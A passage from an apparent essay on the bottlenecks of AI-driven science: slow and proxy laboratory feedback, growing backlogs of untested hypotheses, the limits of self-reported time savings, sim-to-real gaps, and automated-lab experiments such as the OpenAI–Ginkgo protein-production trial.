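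Averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise in feedback only slowly. Halving the random error takes four times as many measurements, which leaves fewer tests for new hypotheses.

Laboratory results can provide more information than a pass or fail. A binding test measures how tightly a protein binds, so it can rank a hundred designs that all work to some degree. Developers can also train on stored measurements, as AlphaFold's did, instead of copying the methods used for mathematics. Stored measurements are free to reuse, and other fields could build similar collections.

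Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists choose which experiments to run while an AI system keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This record could make answers easier to check. It would also improve the coverage of training data, because it would include the failed experiments that researchers seldom publish.

Another approach is to score something researchers can measure sooner. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of research tasks with hidden answers, including the design of virus shells that could carry gene therapies into cells. Clinical trials would take too long to score these designs, so the scoring program uses existing laboratory measurements of how well different shells perform. A second score covers the quality of the investigation, such as whether the system considered alternatives and based its claims on evidence.

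Both substitutes are reasonable, but both can mislead. A shell that does well in a dish may fail in a patient, and a careful investigation can reach a false conclusion. The early trials of amyloid drugs were also careful investigations. Many of the drugs removed amyloid, which was the result researchers could measure soonest, but did not help patients.

### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI makes hypotheses easier to produce but doesn't speed up experiments, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science: Early Insights*, which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published in September 2026, offers some evidence that this is happening. Codreanu and colleagues analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, compiled a list of 2,690 specialised scientific models, and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

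The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

Checking also used up some of the time that AI saved. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that 88% of researchers who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time verifying AI's output, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. The share was highest in health and the life sciences, where checking can mean going back to the laboratory.

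These figures are self-reported, and people can badly misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools are now much better, but the trial is a good reason not to treat seven hours as a measurement. The survey also recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Only about 7% of respondents used it rarely or never.

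Google sells the AI whose benefits the study describes, and Codreanu, who co-led the study, works for Google, which is a reason for caution about the time saved. The findings about checking and backlogs are somewhat more credible because they are less flattering to the product. But they also suit a company that wants governments to invest in the next stage. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) presents validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and research funders.

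The survey cannot show that AI caused the backlogs, because laboratories also fall behind when they lose funding or staff. It also did not measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, though Codreanu told Gamble that they were probably plausible enough to investigate. If only one in a hundred is true, a longer list is mostly a burden, and AI would be more useful for ranking the hypotheses than for adding to them.

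About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most thought it had made research in general more ambitious. Choosing safer projects is reasonable when few ideas can be tested. A researcher who can run only ten experiments a year may prefer ideas that are likely to work, and a model trained on the literature is better at suggesting those than at identifying unusual ideas worth the risk.

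### Simulated experiments and real ones

Simulation is one way to get more tests. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, doubts that it will work for most of the world's problems. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), he borrows the idea of a *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how well a skill works in a simulation and in reality.

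The company Figure used only simulation to train a robot to walk, collecting what it described as years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot could then walk without further changes. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because a hammer slips and turns in the hand, while the floor stays still. If the simulated forces on the hammer are slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that works only in simulation.

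Lee argues that mathematics, programming and games such as Go have almost no gap between training and real use. A training program can apply exactly the same rules, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that passes in Lean. Most other work involves people and a wider world that nobody can simulate well, so Lee expects AI to change it more slowly.

The argument fits what we have seen of checkers that make systematic mistakes. *Virtual cells* are models meant to predict, without a laboratory experiment, how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes them as a new frontier, with several major releases in 2025. If a developer trained an AI scientist on a virtual cell's predictions, for example, it would learn to propose drugs that worked in the virtual cell, and training would reinforce any errors in those predictions.

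But an imperfect simulation can still be useful. A laboratory could use a virtual cell to choose which hundred of 10,000 drugs to test, and then trust only the real tests. Accuracy also varies between problems within one science. Predicted protein shapes are often accurate enough for designing experiments, but nobody can simulate thirty years of Alzheimer's disease in a human brain.

Optimists can reply that automated laboratories reduce the need for simulation because they supply many real results. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a test in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots tried them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next round. Over six rounds, the companies tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40% compared with the previous best method.

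That is about 27 times as many tests as in Anthropic's binder campaign, and it answers Lee for at least one kind of problem. The problem was a favourable one because each mixture needed only a tiny volume of liquid, a machine could measure how much protein it had made, and a cheaper recipe is an improvement whether or not anyone understands it. The companies used only one test protein, so the recipe may not work as well for others.

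Robots can run thousands of such reactions in parallel, but they cannot make a slow disease develop faster. Researchers would still have to wait about twenty years to find out whether removing amyloid from healthy people in their fifties prevents dementia in their seventies.
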